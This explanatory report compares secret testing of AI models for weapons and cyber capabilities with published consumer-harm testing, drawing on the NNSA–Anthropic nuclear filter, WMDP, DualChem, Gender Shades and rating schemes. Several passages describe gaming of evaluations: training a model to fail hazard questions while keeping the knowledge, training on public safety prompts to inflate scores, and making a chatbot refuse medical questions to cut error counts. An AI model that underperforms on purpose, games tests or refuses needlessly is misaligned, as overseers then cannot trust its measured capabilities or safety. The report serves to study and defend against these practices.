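# Secret Testing for Dangerous AI Capabilities and Public Testing for Consumer Harms: Can One Institution Do Both?

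## Two kinds of AI test and the bodies that run them

Developers, governments and charities test artificial-intelligence models such as chatbots for different reasons. Some want to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. They often work with classified material and share their results with only a few people. Others want to know whether a product misleads, discriminates against or harms the people who already use it, and they usually publish their findings and name the product. Several governments now have an institute that tests AI, which raises the question of whether one institute can credibly do both kinds of testing.

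An example of each kind of test shows how much they differ. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal information that would help someone make a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no leading commercial model had run in a top secret environment before. The company did not disclose the findings.

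The other case concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a test of Grok using accounts that represented teenagers. Its researchers reported that Grok did not effectively identify teenage users and that it produced sexually violent language even with its "Kids Mode" switched on. The headline called Grok "not safe for teens". A sceptical reader could open an account and try the same thing, which is not possible with the NNSA's work.

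### What an evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it does when people use it. Each test item is a question or task together with its answer or scoring rule. An item may be a question about laboratory technique, or a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. The testers put the items to a particular version of the model. The choice of version matters because the public version normally has training and filters that make it refuse some requests. The transcript is the record of what the testers typed and what the model answered.

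Testers then score the transcripts. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes using human experts or a second language model, which marks answers against an expert's rubric and which the testers calibrate against human marks. A score means little without a threshold, the level at which somebody ought to act. The institute said it aimed to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold, but described this as work in progress.

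Some evaluations are less like an exam. In expert red teaming, specialists try to make a model misbehave or reveal what it knows. In an uplift study, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than other people do with only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot give participants the actual harmful task.

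A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks or similar catastrophic harm. The developer and the parts of government that deal with such threats use the results to help decide whether to release the model, what safeguards to add and what the state should prepare for. A consumer-facing evaluation tests how an AI product affects the people who use it or are subject to it now, for instance by examining its accuracy, bias, privacy or safety for children. Parents, schools, buyers and regulators use the results to help decide whether to use, buy or restrict the product.

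The two kinds of test differ more clearly in purpose than in subject matter, which can overlap. Common Sense Media's tests for teenagers cover whether a chatbot helps them get dangerous substances, and the AI Security Institute has looked at whether the advice AI gives ordinary people is safe. A weapons tester wants to find the most that a determined person could get out of the model, and refusals get in the way of that. A consumer tester has to leave refusals on because they are part of the product being tested.

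### A hazardous-capability test, step by step

In the United States and Britain, the process depends on the developer's consent. US developers sign voluntary agreements with a testing centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

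Testers prepare before they get the model because the time before a release is short. The UK's AI Security Institute documents and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. NIST says US testers frequently receive a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The UK institute asks for the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse. It also asks to be able to switch filters on and off and to train the model further. Having both versions lets it measure the model's underlying ability and how much of that ability the safeguards hold back.

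Where the model runs depends on how sensitive the material is. The US agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Britain's institute limits each staff group to a named list of people, sets their access by role, and uses code names for companies and individual tests.

The testing itself can escalate. The AI Security Institute described three tiers as its intended practice:

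- automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- tests with manual work, including some expert red teaming, which take one to two weeks;
- full expert red teaming, sometimes with uplift studies, which can take several weeks.

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

The testers keep the transcripts to themselves as far as possible. The institute wants guarantees that a developer will not log its queries, presumably because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them. The developer gets the results before release so that it can strengthen its safeguards. When the institute wrote, it had not settled how much detail to share with them. It wanted companies to trust its findings without seeing its full method, and it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that involved national security.

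The nuclear case shows how little of a secret test's results may become public. Anthropic recounts that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy or medicine. The agency had written the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a filter that sorts conversations automatically, and reported that in preliminary tests on artificial examples the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms. In the same account, Anthropic gave no figure for how much Claude could have told a would-be bomb-maker, which is what the NNSA had set out to learn.

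### A consumer-facing test, step by step

Common Sense Media needs no agreement, because it tests products that are already on sale. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation first asks the company for information and carries on whether or not it gets an answer. Its researchers list the product's features and write a test plan for it. Where they can, they set up accounts as children or teenagers and leave the age protections on. They then pose as a range of young users, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and often repeat a prompt several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

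Testers do all this on the ordinary app or website. The conversations pass through the company's systems, so the company could in principle see them too. Testers therefore can't have the kind of secrecy the NNSA needs, but they have little need for it. The testing can be extensive. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps.

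The scoring combines numbers and judgement. Some severe harms have a numerical threshold. For example, a chatbot must currently recognise at least 95% of clear disclosures that a young user is in crisis. The researchers rate the product on eight principles, from "minimal" to "unacceptable" risk, and then give an overall rating that is deliberately not an average. A harm of the gravest class is enough for an "unacceptable" rating, even if it is rare. The maker sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but it cannot approve or edit the findings. Everyone then receives the result at the same time.

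Common Sense Media discloses a limit to this independence. The institute that runs the tests takes money from industry, including from makers of some products it evaluates, although the institute says it alone controls its standards and results. The organisation also considers only current effects on children, not possible future harms. Because it is a private body, it can embarrass a company but cannot force one to hand over an unreleased model.

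### The public bodies

The US testing centre has had three names in about three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the announcement, in which his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

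The centre's mandate leans heavily towards security and competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks it with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones. It also assesses foreign systems and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The word "unclassified" suggests that the centre leads the open part of the work while other agencies do the secret part. Consumer protection is not among these tasks. The closest work is for government buyers. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, reported that the centre agreed to help federal agencies measure how well AI tools perform in their own offices.

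The centre has $10 million a year for this work, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November 2026 the head of NIST was filling in as director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

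The secret expertise comes in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute formed it on 20 November 2024 and took the chair, a role that has since passed to its successors. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency (NSA);
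- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- the Homeland Security Department, with its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS. It is more like a committee than an agency, because its members bring their own experts, equipment and money. They develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together, on subjects from nuclear security to critical infrastructure. The NSA has a more direct role in a separate scheme. In June 2026 Trump ordered a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, with the NSA's director deciding which models cross the threshold.

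Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. Going by the Associated Press comparison, its budget is roughly $80 million a year. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is, and its remit has been wider than the American one. Besides chemical, biological and cyber misuse, its listed priorities have included the strength of safeguards, AI's ability to act on its own, and "societal impacts", such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. It publishes some of its results and withholds others. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young for that.

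Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, with no separate legal existence, and draws on the Commission's budget. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it supervises companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the company. National authorities oversee most finished AI products, so European law already partly divides the work, but by model and product rather than by secret and public testing.

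### Where a conflict could lie

The two kinds of test may not interfere with each other. One team could probe a model for weapons knowledge in a secure room while another team in the same building used a teenager's account to see how the finished chatbot talks about self-harm. If the two teams' needs do conflict, the cause could be the tests themselves or the institution that runs them.

If the trouble lies in the tests, some results would be useful to the public only in a form that would also help an attacker. Moving the work to another agency would not help, because that agency would hold the same dangerous details. If the trouble lies in the institution, it would arise even when results are safe to publish. An agency that relies on a company's goodwill for early access to its models, and on intelligence services for expertise, may hesitate to publish a damning report on that company's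 chatbot. Separate bodies could remove that hesitation, but they would need a second staff and a second budget.

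## What hazardous-capability testing keeps secret, and why

If publishing a test would help an attacker, some particular part of the test must carry the danger. Testers can withhold six different things:

- the test items;
- the safeguards-removed model that the developer supplies to testers;
- the transcripts;
- the score;
- the pass threshold;
- the fact that a test took place.

Testers often release one kind of information about a test and keep the others secret. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it said how many evaluations CAISI had completed but did not name any tested model or give any scores. People arguing about secrecy can therefore mean different things by "the results" of a weapons test. A legislator who asks for them probably wants the score and the threshold, while an official who refuses may be thinking of the transcripts.

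### Four reasons for withholding

One reason for secrecy is an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will lead to harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies these risks partly by the form in which the information spreads, and three of those forms matter for AI testing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable weapons developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and just learning that somebody has succeeded can encourage others to try. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many methods to choose from, and a list of the ones defenders fear most narrows the search.

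A single test of a model's weapons capabilities can produce all three kinds of hazard. A transcript in which the model correctly solves a dangerous laboratory problem is a data hazard. A report that a model helped a novice past a difficult stage of the work is an idea hazard, even with every technical detail removed. A list of the subjects that a government tests is an attention hazard. Bostrom catalogued such risks without assessing how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of the information. His categories help testers identify possible dangers, but testers who want to keep something secret still have to argue that the danger is large enough to justify it.

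Some tests are also kept secret because they draw on classified knowledge. Writing a good test of weapons knowledge requires knowing which steps are difficult and which published claims are wrong, and in some fields the people who know this learned it from classified work. Their choice of questions can reveal a secret, and so can their grading, because marking a model's answer correct confirms it.

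Companies want to protect their trade secrets. Bostrom counts losing intellectual property to a competitor as a hazard too, but it harms the company rather than the public. Anthropic cited both kinds of concern when it published, with cuts, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It said the full version had more detail on proprietary company information, on information that could enable "threat actors", and on preliminary analyses that it was still refining. Unfinished analysis justifies only a delay in publication.

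Testers also keep material secret to stop developers from gaming the test. In a consumer test, the usual worry is contamination, where items get into a model's training data and raise its score. In a hazard test, the developer may prefer a low score. A developer who had the items could train the model to fail those exact questions without removing any of its related knowledge. This reason for secrecy applies even when the items are harmless.

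How far each reason reaches depends on what the tester is withholding.

| Withheld | Information hazard | Classified source knowledge | Trade secrets | Protection from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Strong where the answer is dangerous | Strong if experts drew on classified work | Weak, unless the test is a commercial product | Strong |
| Safeguards-removed model | Strong: it would answer anybody | Only if the model holds or produces classified information | Strong: the model is the company's main asset | None |
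| Transcripts | Strong where the answers are correct | Strong: questions and corrections show what officials know | Moderate: they can show how filters work | Strong: they contain the items |
| Score | Disputed | Possible, if it confirms an answer | Moderate before release, weak afterwards | Weak |
| Pass threshold | Weak | Possible, if it rests on intelligence about attackers | Weak | Moderate: a developer could aim just below it |
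| Fact of the test | Weak: it draws some attention to the subject | Possible, if it reveals an agency's interest | Strong for an unannounced model | None |

The reasons for secrecy also expire at different times. Once a tester retires a test question, nobody can gain by training a model on it. A company has less to hide about a model after launch. An information hazard lasts until defences improve or the information spreads anyway, and some classified information has no expiry date.

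### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Classification restricts private testers most in the nuclear field, because of an unusual American law. Information normally becomes classified only when the government acts to make it secret. Under the "born secret" doctrine, certain nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment anyone creates it, however they arrived at it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, traces the doctrine to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress had already extended the Manhattan Project's wartime controls into peacetime with an earlier Act in 1946. *Security Classification of Information*, on a Federation of American Scientists website, describes these Acts as the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

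This information is legally called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as any data about how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or how to generate energy from that material. Information stays in this category until the government declassifies it, which never happens automatically.

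The rules apply to companies and private individuals as well as agencies. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. If someone produced the information privately, without a government contract, only the Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can decide whether it is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing.

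The government is known to have classified private work in only a few cases. FAS once reported that it had happened only once, then corrected itself because the director of the Office of Classification had told it of at least one other case, which involved a laser method of separating isotopes. A former director also recalled that the government treated some laser fusion technology as classified when a private company, KMS Fusion, developed it in the early 1970s.

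The law still creates a problem for a private AI tester. Suppose a charity asks a chatbot a series of questions about weapon design, and the model combines published facts into a correct detail that the government has never released. The transcript may count as Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Nobody at the charity has a security clearance, so they can't tell whether the detail is right without showing the transcript to the Energy Department. If the charity publishes before checking, it takes a legal risk, because the regulations provide for penalties, up to criminal ones, when negligence leads to misclassification.

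A model that only repeats widely available material poses less of a problem. If the government has already declassified a subject, the Office of Classification does not classify new information about it that has spread widely in the open literature. But chatbots often combine and rephrase their sources, and it is hard to say when a new combination of published facts becomes new information. Princeton CITP says only that the rules may well apply to AI and could override individual states' attempts to regulate nuclear risks.

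A private body can use open sources to write a test of an AI model's nuclear-weapons knowledge, but it needs the government's help to find out whether it has chosen the right questions.

### What crossed over in the Anthropic–NNSA work

Anthropic said it turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) because nuclear information is sensitive. NNSA staff could question Claude in a secure environment and judge its answers against what they already knew. The public learned of the work in November 2024, when Axios reported that the pilot would run until February and had moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

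The NNSA gave Anthropic three kinds of information: the list of warning signs, example prompts, and, later, feedback on whether the filter built from the list had sorted test conversations correctly.

Anthropic also had its users' data to protect, so it used the NNSA's examples to generate artificial conversations, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the filter, sent the results to the NNSA, adjusted the filter based on the agency's comments, and repeated the cycle.

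According to the published figures, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the test conversations correctly. Every error was therefore a missed weapons query. Since the filter missed 5.2% of those queries and its errors made up 3.8% of the whole test, about 73% of the test conversations must have been weapons queries (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the test used about 300 conversations, only around 80 were harmless. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have nearly an even chance of labelling all 80 correctly. That rate would matter in ordinary use, where presumably most people who mention nuclear weapons are discussing the news or doing homework.

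When Anthropic tried the filter on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, it raised false alarms on some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so the evidence that the filter works outside the laboratory consists of anecdotes from the company that built it.

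Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the filter was 96% accurate, which readers could mistake for a safety score for Claude. Anthropic published no such score, nor any test items, transcripts or threshold. The NNSA's help with the filter suggests that it saw some risk worth reducing, but a cautious agency might have helped even if the model knew almost nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which was the case. Even so, the two organisations turned secret findings into a working safeguard without publishing them, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

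### Tests that leave the worst questions out

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data, so testers in those fields have to decide for themselves, within the limits of export controls, what is too dangerous to publish.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a public test. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Testing weapons knowledge directly would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. A cyberweapon, for example, has several components, and a model that knows little about them can give little help with the weapon.

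To avoid publishing dangerous questions, the researchers dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers advised on whether publication would comply with US export controls. The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private set. It also wrote that it could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), presumably because the list itself would have been an attention hazard.

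Li and colleagues published the rest because they thought private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. Other researchers could use the questions to study "unlearning", which means changing a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. The team's own method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 76.3% to 30.9%, when guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. In a smaller model, the method also removed some introductory virology that students and doctors might want. Researchers were still using the benchmark two years later. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, lists a version with roughly 3,700 questions.

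The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to a biological attack and not the ability to carry one out. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. Beam's developers used only 107 of them, leaving out the 172 that require images. They also ran the newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which deals more directly with dangerous material because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

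In all of these tests, leaving out more hazardous material lets the test designers share the questions more widely but makes a high score weaker evidence of the danger that prompted the test.

More recent testers have hidden the questions while publishing overall scores. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a partnership with CAISSI, the US testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tested about 30 models, which were typically right about half the time, and that the best reached roughly 67%. Scale withheld the questions, but its head of policy gave gaming as the reason, saying that models "overfit" to tests they have seen. Chemistry questions with harmful uses may well be an information hazard too. If gaming were the only concern, Scale could safely publish old questions,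 but it could not if the answers were dangerous.

NIST has also hidden test data in other work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on "sequestered" data. General methods seem much easier to discuss publicly. In November the agency invited public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

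### Does a bare score help an attacker?

A test score could help an attacker even though it contains no instructions. If an institute reports that one model answered 70% of its virology questions correctly and another answered 40%, an attacker could use these figures to choose between the models. A novice who asks both about a dangerous procedure cannot tell which answer is right, but the experts who marked the test can, and if they publish their marks, the novice learns which model is more reliable. This is an attention hazard, because the attacker could already have found both models and the score singles one out. A high score might also persuade somebody to try a plan they had thought hopeless.

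However, the attacker may learn little from published scores for dangerous capabilities that he could not work out from public rankings of general ability, because a model that is better at most things is often better at dangerous things too. Li and colleagues reported biology scores for two open-weight models. Yi-34B beat the smaller Zephyr-7B on both the biology questions (76.3% to 65.5%) and the general knowledge exam (72.9% to 58.5%).

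They also gave both models the 122 private questions. Before and after unlearning, each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, so anyone could have estimated the private score by running the public test. Two models are little evidence, as are 122 questions, and both models are weak by current standards. But the result suggests that hiding a score achieves little when a good public substitute exists.

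A high score is also a poor guide to how much help an attacker would get. Li and colleagues pointed out that a model could do well on their test and still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps needed for a weapon. If the testers used a model with its safeguards removed, the score describes a version the attacker can't obtain, although he may find a way around the public version's refusals. He might learn more from how often a model refuses. DualChem reported that models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. That finding could encourage an attacker, but developers also need to know it.

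The strongest argument for publishing is that defenders need the warning. A testing institute can warn the developer and the security agencies in private, and the NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that private contact can produce a new safeguard. But that work depended on a willing company, and others have to prepare too, including firms that make DNA to order, hospitals, computer network operators, and legislators who must judge whether voluntary testing is enough. An institute cannot brief them all in secret. A hospital manager would also find it hard to justify an expensive precaution with a warning that nobody was allowed to cite.

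Withholding a score can itself reveal information. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If an institute published reassuring scores and withheld alarming ones, a missing score would identify a dangerous model almost as well as a published one. To avoid this, the institute would have to withhold every model's score. Outsiders then couldn't tell a careful institute from one that was protecting a company or itself. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he also wrote that "secrecy breeds corruption", and he quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power.

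None of these tests measured whether attackers look at scores when they choose a model, so both sides rely more on argument than data. For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, a single overall score seems to give an attacker very little, if the developer has had time to strengthen the safeguards before publication. The case for secrecy is much stronger when the score is detailed and the model is open-weight. A breakdown by stage of weapon-making would show an attacker where the model could help and where he would need other sources, and the developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

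## What publication does for tests of present harm

Officials argue over whether publishing the score of a weapons test would help an attacker. A score for how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager would give an attacker almost no help, and testers usually run such a test in order to publish the result. Common Sense Media can't order xAI to change Grok, so it can only tell parents, reporters and legislators what it found and hope that some of them act.

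A published result can lead to change in four ways. Buyers may pick a different product. The firm may fix the fault, out of embarrassment or because it had not known about it. A regulator or court may take up the case. Other researchers may repeat the test and confirm the finding or expose a mistake. Each of these requires different information from the tester.

| Route | The firm's name | The method | The test items |
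|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose differently | Essential | A short summary | Not needed |
| The firm fixes the fault | Not needed in public, but naming adds pressure | Needed to reproduce the fault | A few examples of failures help |
| Regulators and courts act | Essential | Needed in detail, since the firm will contest it | Sometimes needed, but officials can read them in confidence |
| Researchers check the work | Needed, with the exact version of the product | Essential | Needed only to repeat the test exactly |

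A parent who wants to know whether a therapy app is safe will not read the 3,100 exchanges behind Common Sense Media's ratings. Researchers have more use for the test questions, but they can often manage without them. A researcher who writes new questions by the same method can't reproduce the original score exactly, but finds out whether the result depended on the first tester's choice of questions.

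### The audit that named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii

The best direct evidence that naming firms works is old, since it concerns face-analysis software from 2017 and 2018. For a study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again to see whether publication had changed anything.

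Both audits used the same set of photographs of parliamentarians, which Buolamwini and Gebru had assembled because the usual test sets contained too few women and dark-skinned people. Their set was 44.6% women and 46.4% darker-skinned people. The testers counted errors separately for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

"Gender Shades" borrowed its way of announcing results from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public. The companies received the paper on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini thought it mattered that the audit named several competitors at once, since each would worry about falling behind if another fixed its product first.

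The second audit, run on 21 August 2018, added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
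| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

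This is good evidence that the firms could fix the fault quickly, and weaker evidence that publication made them do it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. They were also not a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces were using its product, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, yet still had a large gap when it was tested. The lack of public pressure may explain that delay, but Kairos was also much smaller than Microsoft or IBM, which may explain it equally well.

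Amazon's later record strengthens the case. Amazon released an updated product after the second audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit of several face-analysis tasks, found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which earlier audits had publicly named them.

*Saving Face* drew a less optimistic conclusion from the same result: public audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test. A company can fix a publicized fault and leave a similar one in another task its face-analysis product performs, such as estimating a person's age or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On the latter task, NIST's 2019 tests of 189 algorithms found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

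IBM's case shows why a tester has to release its method along with its results. IBM tested its new version on its own replica of the photographs and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had counted every answer. A customer who had only the two percentages could not have chosen between them.

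Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had shared the test photographs with the public or with any company between the two audits. The named firms still cut their errors, using the published description of the test and their own new data. They needed to know what they were getting wrong and for whom, but they did not need the photographs themselves.

Officials and campaigners also used the results. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. The audit probably contributed to these decisions, but nobody can say how much, because they came during nationwide protests over race and policing.

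### Restaurants got cleaner, surgeons got choosier

Economists have studied public ratings for much longer than anybody has rated chatbots, and some of the ratings did harm.

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers began to consider hygiene when choosing where to eat, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants did not explain all of the health improvement, so the restaurants themselves had presumably become cleaner. Ho and colleagues disputed the hospital result in a 2019 re-analysis, so the rise in inspection scores is the safer finding. Even that rise needs some caution, because an inspector may round up a borderline score when the owner is standing next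 to him and the grade in the window depends on it.

The grade card gives about as little information as a tester could publish. Diners see one letter in the restaurant's window, not the inspector's notes. But hygiene is easy to grade because nearly everybody wants the same amount of it. Leslie warned that a report card for health insurers might work less well (Stanford GSB, 2005). Some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care, and insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria were poor.

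Something similar had already happened in heart surgery after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass operations in the early 1990s. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by declining to operate on people who are likely to die. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) found in *Is More Information Better?* that providers did select their patients, and that the report cards led to higher spending and worse health overall, particularly for sicker patients. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals gave severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

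The report cards also did some good. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion to the short run. They could detect the harm because they followed older patients who were at risk of needing surgery, whether or not they got it. Someone who looked only at patients who had surgery might have seen death rates fall and called the policy a success.

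A chatbot's developer can do the equivalent of turning away sick patients by making the chatbot refuse questions. Suppose a tester publishes the share of a chatbot's medical answers that contain a dangerous mistake. The developer can bring that number close to zero by having the chatbot decline most medical questions, including ones it used to answer well. People with a worrying symptom would then get no help, or would ask a chatbot that nobody had rated. A tester can guard against this by counting everybody who asked, as the economists did, so that an unnecessary refusal counts against the product. Keeping the score secret would also remove the incentive to cheat, but the developer would lose the incentive to improve.

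### Why a test of chatbots hides some of its questions

Common Sense Media's 2026 ratings of Grok and the therapy apps work roughly like the hygiene card, giving a product's name and an overall risk level. In the published work described here, no one has yet retested these products to see whether they improved after the ratings came out, as Raji and Buolamwini did for the products named in Gender Shades. The ratings therefore show how the products behaved when tested, but not whether publication led to any improvement.

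To find out what they achieved, somebody would have to go back and test the products again.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that writes standard tests for AI systems, runs one called AILuminate that works more like an exam. It sends a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers and grades how well the chatbot resists. MLCommons lets developers practise on some of the prompts and hides others.

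The reason to hide test questions is contamination. Developers train chatbots on vast amounts of internet text, and a published test soon becomes part of it as people copy the questions to other websites, discuss the answers and post their own results. A model that has seen a question in training may repeat the right answer without having learnt how to answer a slightly different one. This can happen by accident, or a developer can deliberately train a model on the questions to get a good grade.

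Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 70% of the prompts in a published set of 1,000. Its developer trains it on 500 of them until it answers all of those safely, and its behaviour on everything else stays the same. The chatbot now scores 100% on half of the test and 70% on the other half, or 85% overall. A teenager who describes a crisis in her own words still gets a safe answer only 70% of the time, but her parents have read 85%. A consumer test that includes prompts the developer trained on can therefore be worse than no test, because it reassures people about a fault that is still there.

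Hiding prompts prevents developers from training on them, and a tester who has both hidden and public prompts can also detect training on the public ones. If a chatbot scores 85% on the public prompts and 70% on hidden prompts of equal difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones.

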